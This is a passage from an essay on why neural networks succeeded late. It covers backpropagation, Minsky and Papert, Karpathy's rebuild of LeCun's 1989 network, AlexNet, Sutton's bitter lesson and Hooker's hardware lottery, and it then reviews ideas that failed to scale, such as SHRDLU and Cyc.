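Training the inner units is hard because of the threshold. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1, a tiny change to one of its weights usually changes nothing, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve solves this, because every small change to a weight then has a small effect on the final error. *Backpropagation* calculates these effects efficiently, working backwards from the output through each layer, and training then moves every weight in the direction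 that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described how to apply this to neural networks in the 1970s, but few people noticed until Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their demonstrations in 1986.

Interest returned quickly. A magazine article from the end of the decade, republished in Popular Science's *From the archives*, reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks and that a recent meeting had drawn 2,000 participants. It also said a study by DARPA (formerly ARPA) had recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years.

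The demonstrations were tiny. In one, from a paper that helped revive the field, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two inner units to detect whether a row of six points was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, and the network's solution used weights in the ratio 1:2:4. Extending that solution to a row of 100 points would require the largest weight to be about 6 × 10¹⁴ times the smallest. Minsky and Papert had warned in 1969 about solutions whose weights grow like this.

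Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a prologue and an epilogue because, according to Liu, they felt that people had failed to learn its lesson and that history was repeating itself. In the epilogue, they doubted that small demonstrations of backpropagation would carry over to large problems. Minsky made the same case in his ONR report, which refers to the new chapters for details. He identified specific problems of simple networks and conjectured that they would become "increasingly serious as the experiments are scaled up in size".

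One was interference between tasks, which he expected to get worse as a network grew if a single highly connected network had to learn several different kinds of task. This was a reasonable guess in 1988, when nobody had trained a large network on many tasks at once. It was wrong in the most important respect, since large language models translate, write programs and answer questions with one set of weights.

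He also expected networks to have trouble with basically serial tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, and that doubt has held up better. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, which is one reason language models do better on long problems when they write out intermediate steps. His third complaint was that adding up many weighted influences makes it impossible to recover what each one contributed. He was right that networks would be opaque, but he went too far in inferring that they would tend to become unable to reason.

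Minsky and Papert were right at the time that nobody had shown backpropagation working on large problems, but their prediction that it would fail on them was just as untested. Minsky acknowledged in his report that not much was known yet and that "only the future will tell which view is more realistic".

### The second decline

Neural networks lost ground again in the mid-1990s, for different reasons. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a method that separates categories of examples by the widest possible gap. Training a support vector machine always leads to the best solution for the chosen settings, while training a neural network can produce many different solutions and takes a lot of trial and error.

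On the datasets of the time, researchers gave up little accuracy by switching away from neural networks. In 1998 LeCun's group compared many methods on the MNIST digits. Their own neural network, LeNet-5, misread 0.8% of the test images when trained with distorted copies of the digits, the same error rate as the best support vector machine. On this evidence, it was sensible to prefer support vector machines, which had the better theory. Fourteen years later, in a much larger test on photographs, a neural network made little more than half as many errors as its nearest rival.

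### Computation, data and know-how

By 2012, researchers had faster computers, far larger datasets, and a much better understanding of how to train networks. These changes could each explain part of the difference, and several experiments help to separate their effects.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun's group had published in 1989. The network read handwritten digits from postal codes, had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 16-by-16-pixel images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

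Karpathy then asked how much better the same small network could have done in 1989 with modern knowledge. He replaced the measure of error used in training, which removed all mistakes on the training images but raised the test errors slightly, to 87. A modern optimiser cut them to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, for more variety, cut them to 43. He then added dropout, which switches off units at random during training, and a simpler activation function, which together reduced the errors to 32. These changes would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve.

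He also tried giving the network about seven times as many images.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods of 1989** | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| **Modern methods** | 32 errors | 24 errors |

In this experiment, know-how reduced errors more than additional data did, and the two together cut errors by about 70%. Karpathy judged each change on the same test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. The larger gaps are convincing, but luck could explain much of the difference between 32 and 24 errors.

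He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that, in 1989, he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. Some modern techniques did not help because they matter only in much larger networks. He tried a miniature vision Transformer, a newer design that does very well on large image datasets, but at this size it performed worse than the old design. A researcher who had thought of it in 1989 would have found that it performed worse and probably dropped it.

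Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) came close to the opposite experiment, keeping the old method and adding computation. At the time, many researchers believed that plain backpropagation could not train networks with many layers, and that each layer needed a separate round of preliminary training. Cireşan and colleagues used plain backpropagation on simple, fully connected networks without preliminary training. They ran it on graphics processors, video-game chips that perform many calculations at once, which made training about 40 times as fast.

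Larger networks were more accurate. One with 1.3 million weights misread 0.49% of the MNIST test digits, and one with 12.1 million misread 0.35%, the best result anyone had reported at the time. The larger network took 114.5 hours to train and would have taken more than six months on an ordinary processor. Researchers had blamed the algorithm, but a large part of the problem was that nobody had trained a big enough network for long enough. The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of computation, though, because Cireşan and colleagues also distorted the training images afresh on every pass, which gave the network an almost endless supply of slightly different digits to learn from.

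AlexNet brought all three ingredients together in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. AlexNet missed on 15.3% of the test photographs. The runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed image features, missed on 26.2%. The previous year's winner had missed on 25.8%, so the older approach had stopped improving. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, more than 6,000 times as many as the 1989 digit reader, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards sold for playing video games.

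The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of several networks, but a single network missed 18.2% of the photographs in a separate check, still far fewer than the runner-up missed.

The contest's 1.2 million training photographs were barely enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the network fitted its training images too closely when they left out either dropout or the cropped and mirrored copies they had added to the images. Without the copies, they said, they would have had to use a much smaller network. In a smaller experiment, a network with their simpler activation function reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the traditional function. A researcher who had the two graphics cards but not the photographs or these techniques would probably have got a disappointing result.

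Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much know-how was still missing in 2012 by training a series of later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counting the computation used. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computer hardware, would have made the work about 11 times cheaper. The figure of 44 depends somewhat on how long AlexNet's developers trained it, and would have been 30 if they had stopped when it was almost as accurate.

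This makes it harder to argue that computation was the main obstacle and know-how a minor one. The two also depended on each other. Hernandez and Brown credit part of the gain to techniques such as residual connections, which let information skip past layers. Karpathy lists residual connections among the innovations that become relevant only in much larger models. Researchers could not easily have discovered them on the computers of 1989, because the networks of that time did not have the problem residual connections solve.

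### Would a larger test in 1975 or 1995 have worked?

If a funder had paid for a much larger test in 1975, researchers would almost certainly have built a bigger perceptron with fixed inner units, because that was the machine they knew how to train. Minsky and Papert's results would have applied to it directly. It might have read clearly printed letters, but it would have struggled with anything harder, and the funder would have concluded that neural networks fail even with generous resources. That conclusion would have been much harder to overturn than the one in Minsky and Papert's book.

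The answer is different for backpropagation, at least for a modest task. Karpathy's figures for the size of the 1989 digit reader imply that training it took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1976, could perform up to 160 million operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, it would have trained the digit reader in a little over an hour. So by the mid-1970s there was enough computing power to train a useful neural network, though on a machine that cost millions of dollars. Researchers lacked a widely known training method and a reason to spend so much on reading postal codes.

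Commenters under Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* disagree about whether neural networks could have succeeded earlier. One says that several successes of the 1990s used networks with around 20,000 weights, which engineers could have built in the 1960s, and mentions a learning machine from 1962 that already stored its weights in magnetic memory. A computer engineer replies that such networks may have been possible but were not economical. A conventional program reuses a small amount of expensive circuitry, while a neural network has to read every weight to produce each answer. The engineer adds that ordinary programs were already reading printed characters more cheaply. Both can be right. An earlier demonstration was technically possible, but it would have faced cheaper competition, much as Rosenblatt's machines did.

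By 1995 the training method was well known, so a larger test would have been fairer. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, several million times as much as the digit reader's. The fastest computer in the world in 1995, the Numerical Wind Tunnel in Japan, performed about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations per second on a standard benchmark. If a neural network could have used the machine as efficiently as the benchmark did, training AlexNet would have taken about five weeks, or less than a day with the methods of 2019.

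But the web was too young to supply a million varied photographs, and nobody had a cheap way to label them. A team with five weeks on that computer would have had to train on thousands of images, without dropout and with activation functions that slow learning. The network would most likely have memorised its training images and done badly on new ones, and support vector machines would have beaten it at a tiny fraction of the price. This is speculation, and a clever team might have found some of the missing techniques sooner by practising on a large network. But that would have taken many large runs, and after an expensive failure the funder would probably not have paid for a second.

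So the heading's question has a different answer for each period. In the 1960s, researchers tested a version of the idea that really was too weak, and then generalised too far from its failure. In the 1990s, the tests were too small to show the advantage of neural networks, but larger tests would have been premature until the other ingredients arrived. The mistake in both periods was to treat the results as a verdict on neural networks in general. Spending less on them while they were losing was often reasonable. (Whether researchers should therefore have waited for cheaper computation is the subject of Sutton's "bitter lesson" and Hooker's "hardware lottery".)

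### What kept the work alive

Neural network research could survive its years out of favour without a wealthy funder because it was cheap. A professor with a few students and a workstation could keep improving the methods, and several small groups did so in Canada, Switzerland, the United States and elsewhere. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme led by Hinton that brought many of these researchers together. Its funding was modest by the standards of later AI research and paid for meetings and collaboration rather than a single large experiment. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students in Toronto when they built AlexNet.

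The groups also had working products. Minsky acknowledged in 1988 that simple adaptive networks had "a long history of successful use on smaller scales". LeCun's group turned its digit reader into a system that read the amounts on bank cheques, and by 1998 it was processing several million cheques a day. The banks had no stake in whether neural networks were the future of AI, and they would have replaced the system if it misread too many cheques or if a cheaper one worked as well.

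This is the main difference between these groups and a group that spends years on toy problems. The 1989 network was tiny, but its job was to read digits from real mail and its images came from that mail, so the experiment was already a test at scale for that task. A digit dataset becomes a toy setting when researchers use it to stand in for another task, such as recognising photographs. The neural network groups often did that too, and their digit results didn't prove that the same methods would work on photographs. But they also entered public comparisons with rival methods, and in 2012 they achieved a result that even sceptics had to take seriously, in a contest that other people had designed.

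## Does the bitter lesson say to wait for more compute?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay about 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for relying on computation, but he did not recommend waiting for more of it. A researcher whose own idea keeps failing could see a reason to wait in the history of neural networks, which lost to their rivals for decades and won once people had enough computation, data and know-how. Sutton's argument is about which kind of method wins in the long run, so it is of limited help to someone deciding whether to keep one particular method.

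### What Sutton claimed

Sutton claims that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount of it, in which case building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. He names two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation they get: search, which tries out many possible moves or solutions, and learning.

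He gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern 20 years later, adding learning from self-play to the search. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks such as AlexNet replaced programs that looked for edges, cylinders or hand-designed features.

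In each case, according to Sutton, researchers built their own knowledge into the system. This "always helps in the short term" and is satisfying. Later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way, until a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. The two approaches could coexist in principle, but working on one takes time from the other, and researchers grow attached to the one they have invested in.

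*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) explains why the gains levelled off in one field. Several projects relied on people to mark up the meaning of sentences by hand. The formal representations were logically sound, but annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so the systems could grow only as fast as human effort did. Cheaper computers don't help a method that is short of human labour. (Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand, depended on human labour too.)

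The bitter lesson is compatible with specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of protein folding. As computation grows, developers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

### The stronger reading

Sutton's essay doesn't imply that a researcher should keep every failing general method until computers improve. She might conclude this from the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need", which *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces to the essay. Suppose ten general methods compete in each of four fields, and one wins in each. General methods would then have won in every field, as Sutton says, but 36 of the 40 would still have failed.

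Sutton's examples don't include a general method that got plenty of computation and failed anyway. The perceptron of the 1960s is a candidate, if Minsky and Papert were right that larger versions usually did little better. Sutton also writes that the older approach proved a waste of time once computation was plentiful and researchers had found a way to use it well. Readers tend to forget the second condition, which deep networks didn't meet in 1975 because no way of training them was widely known.

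The wait can also be very long. Hernandez and Brown put Moore's law at about an 11-fold improvement in seven years. In the earlier worked example, the new method overtook the old one at about 9,000 times the computation of the small test. At that rate, a researcher with a fixed budget would have to wait about 27 years to afford that much computation.

The developers of large models did not wait for cheaper hardware. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Roughly 14 years later, current training runs take about 10²⁶, or 200 million times as much. At the rate Hernandez and Brown used, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of about 120. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips, running them for longer and using chips designed for neural networks. They paid for this because the networks already worked. Nobody is likely to spend that much on an idea that is still failing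 its tests, so the idea benefits only from the slow fall in hardware prices.

### Brooks's reply

About a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI researchers had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it from their systems. Image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People designed it that way because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this from data would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the rest of the network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the images.

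Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the colour a camera records depends on the light, and tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to allow for this. Brooks argues that people who assemble images to teach a network about colour and light are building in knowledge just as much as people who program it directly.

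Sutton had already granted part of this when he acknowledged in his essay that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain other assumptions. So he and Brooks disagree about how much knowledge to build in, and what kind. A commenter under Brooks's post suggests encoding knowledge in a way that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones. Convolution comes close to doing this, but a fixed list of hand-designed features doesn't, because the system can't use a feature nobody thought of.

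Brooks is right that people still do a lot of the work, but they can design a network once and use it for thousands of tasks, whereas hand-built knowledge needs new work for each task. Even convolution matters less with enough data, since Vision Transformers assume much less about images and still succeed on large datasets.

Brooks's economic objections are stronger. He reported that, according to some computer architects, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. At that rate, the 27-year wait would become about 260 years. He also complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks, and that the computers in self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including human effort and power. Large companies have since paid for enormous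 amounts of computation, so a slowdown in single chips did not stop them. The objection still applies to researchers without such a backer.

### The hardware lottery

Some ideas need a different kind of computation, and more of the usual kind won't help them much. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that suits that hardware and software poorly can look like a failure.

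Neural networks are her main example. Training one is mostly multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because the data has to pass through a single channel between the processor and its memory. Graphics processors are much faster at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that classified cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors. Software was an obstacle too, because LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

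Hooker attributes the long delay in accepting deep neural networks largely to hardware. That may be too strong, because AlexNet also depended heavily on its photographs and training techniques. Her broader claim, that a breakthrough needs several things to go right and fails if any one is missing, fits the history better.

If an idea runs badly on current chips, waiting may leave it worse off. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods with a proven market. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other chips built for matrix multiplication. Each new chip that speeds up only matrix multiplication puts such an idea further behind. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about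 text diffusion models, which could eventually prove better than Transformers but lack efficient hardware.

A researcher can partly separate the merits of her idea from the effects of the hardware by counting operations instead of hours. If her method needs fewer FLOPs than its rival to reach the same accuracy but takes longer, the hardware or software is probably slowing it down. If it also needs more FLOPs, a better-suited chip will have to make up for the extra operations too. The comparison is imperfect because some operations are inherently harder to run in parallel. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so a researcher can blame a failure on the chips as easily as on a lack of compute.

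A researcher can do more than wait. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Writing efficient code for an unusual operation also shows how much of the gap was due to poor software. MiniMax faced this software problem with linear attention.

### Sutton on large language models

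Sutton doubts that the bitter lesson justifies building larger language models, though many people have cited it for that purpose. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models do use massive computation, and improve with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

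Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they started with.

The evidence so far favours Patel on one point. DeepSeek started with a model trained on human text and improved it greatly through reinforcement learning. Sutton has also praised a system of this kind, the programming tool Claude Code, which is built on a language model. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he counts it among systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery" because it can check whether its programs run correctly. But he also wants systems that keep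 learning throughout their lives, and he may yet be right that language models are a poor starting point for that.

In 2026 Sutton co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks had given for the brain. So Sutton is looking for better methods rather than waiting for larger computers. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

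Sutton and the developers of language models both appeal to the bitter lesson and expect the method that scales best to win, but they disagree about which method that is. Someone choosing between two research projects also has to judge which one will scale better.

### What would count against "it needs more compute"?

After any failure, a researcher can claim that her idea needs more compute, and if a larger test fails, she can claim that it needs even more. The claim can be tested only if she says beforehand how much compute the idea needs and what improvement to expect with less.

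Hooker notes that people often think of an algorithm's scalability as a gradient, meaning how much its performance rises as its resources grow. This suggests that an idea is worth continuing to work on if it improves steadily as computation grows within the range already tested, even while it performs worse than the baseline, the simple existing method it must beat. A researcher can apply this test to experiments she can already run, and her idea can fail it.

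A researcher has to compare how much a new method improves with more compute to how much the baseline does, because the baseline improves too. Suppose three new methods start 20% behind a baseline whose reducible loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05. Method A has an exponent of 0.07, B has 0.05 and C has 0.03.

| Computation, relative to the smallest test | A's loss above the baseline's | B's loss above the baseline's | C's loss above the baseline's |
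|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| 100 | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 38% |

All three methods improve with more computation, but B never catches up and C falls further behind. Only A gives a reason to run a larger test. The researcher needs to cover at least a tenfold range, repeat her runs and tune each size separately, because otherwise luck or bad settings could easily produce any of these patterns.

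By this standard, there was little reason to be patient with the perceptrons that Minsky and Papert described, but more reason to be patient with reinforcement learning. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, was in some sense merely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon with a new way of searching. TD-Gammon was an earlier program that learned backgammon and, in Sutton's account, beat the world's best players. People who kept working on this approach needed much less faith than people who persist after repeated failures, because they were extending a success to a harder game.

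### Thresholds and ceilings

Insisting on a rising curve wrongly rules out ideas that do nothing until a model has some necessary ability. Anyone who followed this rule would have stopped DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning after the first two models showed no meaningful improvement.

In such a case, the researcher can name the missing ability and measure that instead. If her method needs a model that can find mistakes in an argument, she can test whether larger models find more of them. She can also have people find the mistakes in a small trial, to see whether the rest of the method works. If models acquire the ability and the method still fails, she can no longer blame the failure on the missing ability.

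The criterion also overrates methods that improve steadily and then stop. The hand-annotated language systems ran out of human labour, and Sutton expects language models to run out of human text. Researchers can't predict such a limit from a rising curve if the resource that later runs short was plentiful throughout the tests, so they should work out what else has to grow with computation, and whether it can.

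Researchers can also easily mistake slow, steady improvement for a ceiling. In 2020 Hooker illustrated diminishing returns with two image-recognition networks, Inception V3 and V4. V4 had almost twice as many parameters (41.1 million compared with 21.8 million), but its accuracy on ImageNet was only 80%, compared with 78.8%, which is about 6% fewer errors. A method that is still improving steadily can have gains this small. If a language model's reducible loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.07, that loss falls by only about 5% each time computation doubles, but it keeps falling at that rate. The difference from a ceiling becomes visible over several tenfold increases in computation, because a power law cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage each time, while a method approaching a ceiling gains less and less.

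## Which ideas were developed for years and never worked at scale?

Symbolic AI won the competition for funding after 1969, but it also had trouble with scale. Around 1970, its programs did impressive things in *microworlds*, tiny artificial settings such as a table with a few blocks on it, but nobody could extend them to the real world. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, was an attempt to fix this by having people type in common-sense knowledge. It grew for decades but never learned for itself, as its founder had hoped it would. Neural network researchers had a similar problem with learning rules modelled on the brain. These rules did well on handwritten digits but failed badly on photographs in 2018. Some have done much better since, so they are only partly a failure.

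### SHRDLU's table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970, for his doctoral thesis. A user typed instructions in ordinary English, and the program moved blocks and pyramids around a simulated table. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding, answer questions about what it had done and why, and use a new word such as "steeple" once the user had defined it.

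SHRDLU could also handle ambiguous instructions, such as "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Either the pyramid is on a block and has to go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid has to go on top of it. SHRDLU could choose by checking where everything was. If no pyramid was on a block, the first reading had to be wrong. This worked because the program had a complete list of the objects, their positions and the possible moves, and about 50 words were enough to describe them all.

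Nobody has such a list for the world that most English sentences describe. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, repeats an example from Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers assume Mary wants the dog. If the second sentence were "She smashed it", they would assume she smashed the window. To work out what "it" refers to, a program needs some information about pets, shops and glass.

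Dreyfus recalls that after SHRDLU and similar successes, it looked as if researchers only had to extend microworlds, combine them and make them more realistic. Minsky announced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The closest thing to a decisive test came when researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories. The programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

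A much simpler test, letting strangers question SHRDLU about its own table of blocks, would have revealed part of the problem earlier. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through the program's famous demonstration dialogue line by line. He said the pressure was "for something you could demo", and nobody had tried to make the program good enough for another person to sit down and move blocks with it. It would probably cope with a question close to one in the dialogue, he said, but it had not been shown to handle whatever a stranger might ask about the blocks.

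### The combinatorial explosion

The best-known argument that microworlds would not scale up came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Britain's Science Research Council asked him, as an outsider, to survey AI and help it decide what to fund. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster.

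Suppose a program answers questions by trying every group of three facts it knows. With 50 facts there are 19,600 groups, and with 5,000 facts there are about 21 billion, so a hundred times as many facts require about a million times as much computation. If the program has to try groups of five, the same increase in facts requires about 12 billion times as much. Because the computation grows so fast, Lighthill thought it would quickly cancel out any benefit from faster computers.

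Researchers could hold the explosion back with heuristics, rules that people derived from their own experience of a problem. Lighthill considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because the programs then depended on human intelligence. Chess programs, for example, looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. He concluded that AI worked when programmers put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject and disappointed when they aimed for generality. (Sutton's bitter lesson is close to the opposite.)

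In a postscript, Lighthill discussed SHRDLU, which had made many researchers optimistic again. He admired it but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. SHRDLU's world was so restricted that standard theorem-proving techniques could resolve ambiguous sentences. He expected the combinatorial explosion to "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider world.

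Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering and found that AI's work on pattern recognition was not yet competitive with conventional methods. One British company had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Another was selling conventional programs that analysed microscope images.

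He was right about microworlds, but some of his other judgements turned out to be wrong. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters seemed completely out of reach, and 17 years later LeCun's network was reading handwritten digits from real mail. The combinatorial argument applies to programs that search through combinations of stored facts. A network that has learned to recognise a 7 doesn't search this way, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to fail.

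Lighthill divided AI into automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot-building meant to bridge the two, and he thought the third was failing. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that this scheme left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of intelligent behaviour in its own right. But he also complained about AI papers that announce that a computer has done something new without explaining how. According to a note on the *Lighthill Report* by the website Complex Events, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. This reaction went further than Lighthill's evidence justified, since he had supported the work on automation and on the nervous system.

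### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of symbolic AI since 1965, had a more general objection to the hopes for microworlds. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the *first-step fallacy*, the belief that early success shows a project is on its way to its goal. Climbing a hill takes someone upwards, but it doesn't show that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

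Dreyfus's critics thought he was too harsh about early work. In a 1968 reply quoted in Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, complained that Dreyfus judged each piece of AI research by whether it had produced intelligence. Papert compared this to judging aerodynamics researchers by their ability to fly. This is a fair defence of building SHRDLU, since a small program can teach researchers something about language, but it doesn't support the prediction that bigger microworlds would add up to general intelligence.

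The main weakness of the first-step objection is that it applies equally well to ideas that later succeed. In 1992 Dreyfus wondered whether neural network researchers, like the AI researchers of the 1960s, were relying on successes that might not generalise. That was a reasonable worry, but he would have been wrong to conclude that they should stop. In 2012, the year of AlexNet, he still saw no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI. The objection is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on a demonstration, but it can't be used to tell whether the demonstrated approach will stall or eventually work.

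Researchers could have learned more by enlarging a microworld in stages and measuring how much programming each stage took. If doubling the number of objects and words had taken twice as much programming, there would have been some hope of going further, but if it had taken ten times as much, they could have seen that the project was in trouble long before anyone tried children's stories.

### Cyc

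Lenat agreed that microworlds could not grow. He wrote that a programmer who chooses concepts to suit one narrow task will "win in the short run" but get stuck when trying to scale up the program. He thought the remedy was to write down the knowledge that people take for granted, in a form general enough for any task. In July 1984 he started Cyc as a ten-year project at MCC, an American research consortium.

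Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language similar to mathematical logic. One rule states that every animal with a spinal cord has a female animal as its mother. Others covered matters too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as Lenat's example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also there. A separate program, the inference engine, combined these statements to draw conclusions.

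Lenat expected people to type in only part of Cyc's knowledge. Once it had enough, Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading books and articles. In a television series of the early 1990s, he put Cyc's chance of success at 60%. He also said it needed a knowledge base 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as that of a typical expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules to a narrow field). MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system of the 1970s, had about 500 rules. On that basis, Lenat's target was 5 million to 50 million rules, though it would be higher if the baseline were a larger expert system.

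The ten years ended in 1994, when Cyc had about 1 million hand-written statements. A new company, Cycorp, took over development in January 1995, and the database kept growing.

| | 1994 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **Terms (names for things, categories and relations)** | about 100,000 | about 1.5 million |
| **Statements** | about 1 million | about 24.5 million |

By 2002, the project had used $60 million and 600 person-years of work. Liu put the totals after 40 years at roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

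So Cyc reached most of the scale that Lenat, its founder, had asked for, at least in number of statements. It also passed the 10 million facts that, according to Dreyfus, Minsky had once hoped would be enough for common sense. But people had still written most of the database by hand. If Lenat's theory had been right, the hand-written share should have shrunk as Cyc learned more from reading.

Cyc did produce some useful software. The Cleveland Clinic used it to let medical researchers ask questions about heart and chest surgery in ordinary English. Other applications assessed the security of computer networks, stored information about terrorism and helped schoolchildren with mathematics. Cycorp lasted far longer than most AI companies, and in 2014 Lenat said it had no outside investors and no debt. But these applications were the narrow kind that Cyc was supposed to go beyond. The machine-learning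 researcher Pedro Domingos called the project a "catastrophic failure".

Dreyfus had given two reasons in 1992 for expecting this, one of which was about search. To understand a sentence, Cyc would have to find the few relevant facts among millions, and each new fact would make that harder. People, by contrast, seem to recall what matters more easily as they learn more about a subject. Lenat accepted that search tends to slow down and proposed to add knowledge about which knowledge to use. He planned to wait until Cyc was finding many distant analogies, but slowly, and then study how people narrow the search and add that to the system. Dreyfus replied that this would only add more facts to search through. Whoever was right, Lenat had left the problem most likely to get worse with scale until after he had done the part he knew how to do.

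Dreyfus's other reason was that common sense consists largely of skills rather than facts. He argued that people understand Mary and the shop window by imagining how they would feel and what they would do, and that this requires a body. This part of his case now looks weak, because language models handle such sentences well after learning from text, without a body. They also have no hand-written list of facts, so their success does not vindicate Cyc's method. Programs do need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, as Lenat believed, but he was wrong to expect that people could write enough of it down to get learning started.

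Lenat had named a scale in advance, and Cyc had roughly reached it. A defender of Cyc could still say that it needed ten times as many statements, which would be hard to disprove. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later argued that language models would be more trustworthy if they borrowed Cyc's explicit reasoning, which may be true but is a different and more modest claim.

### Learning rules modelled on the brain

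Backpropagation trains networks well, but a brain could hardly use it. The algorithm sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Connections between neurons run one way, so a brain would need separate return connections with exactly matching strengths. The error signals would also have to pass through the neurons without affecting their activity, and neuroscientists know of no feedback mechanism that works this way.

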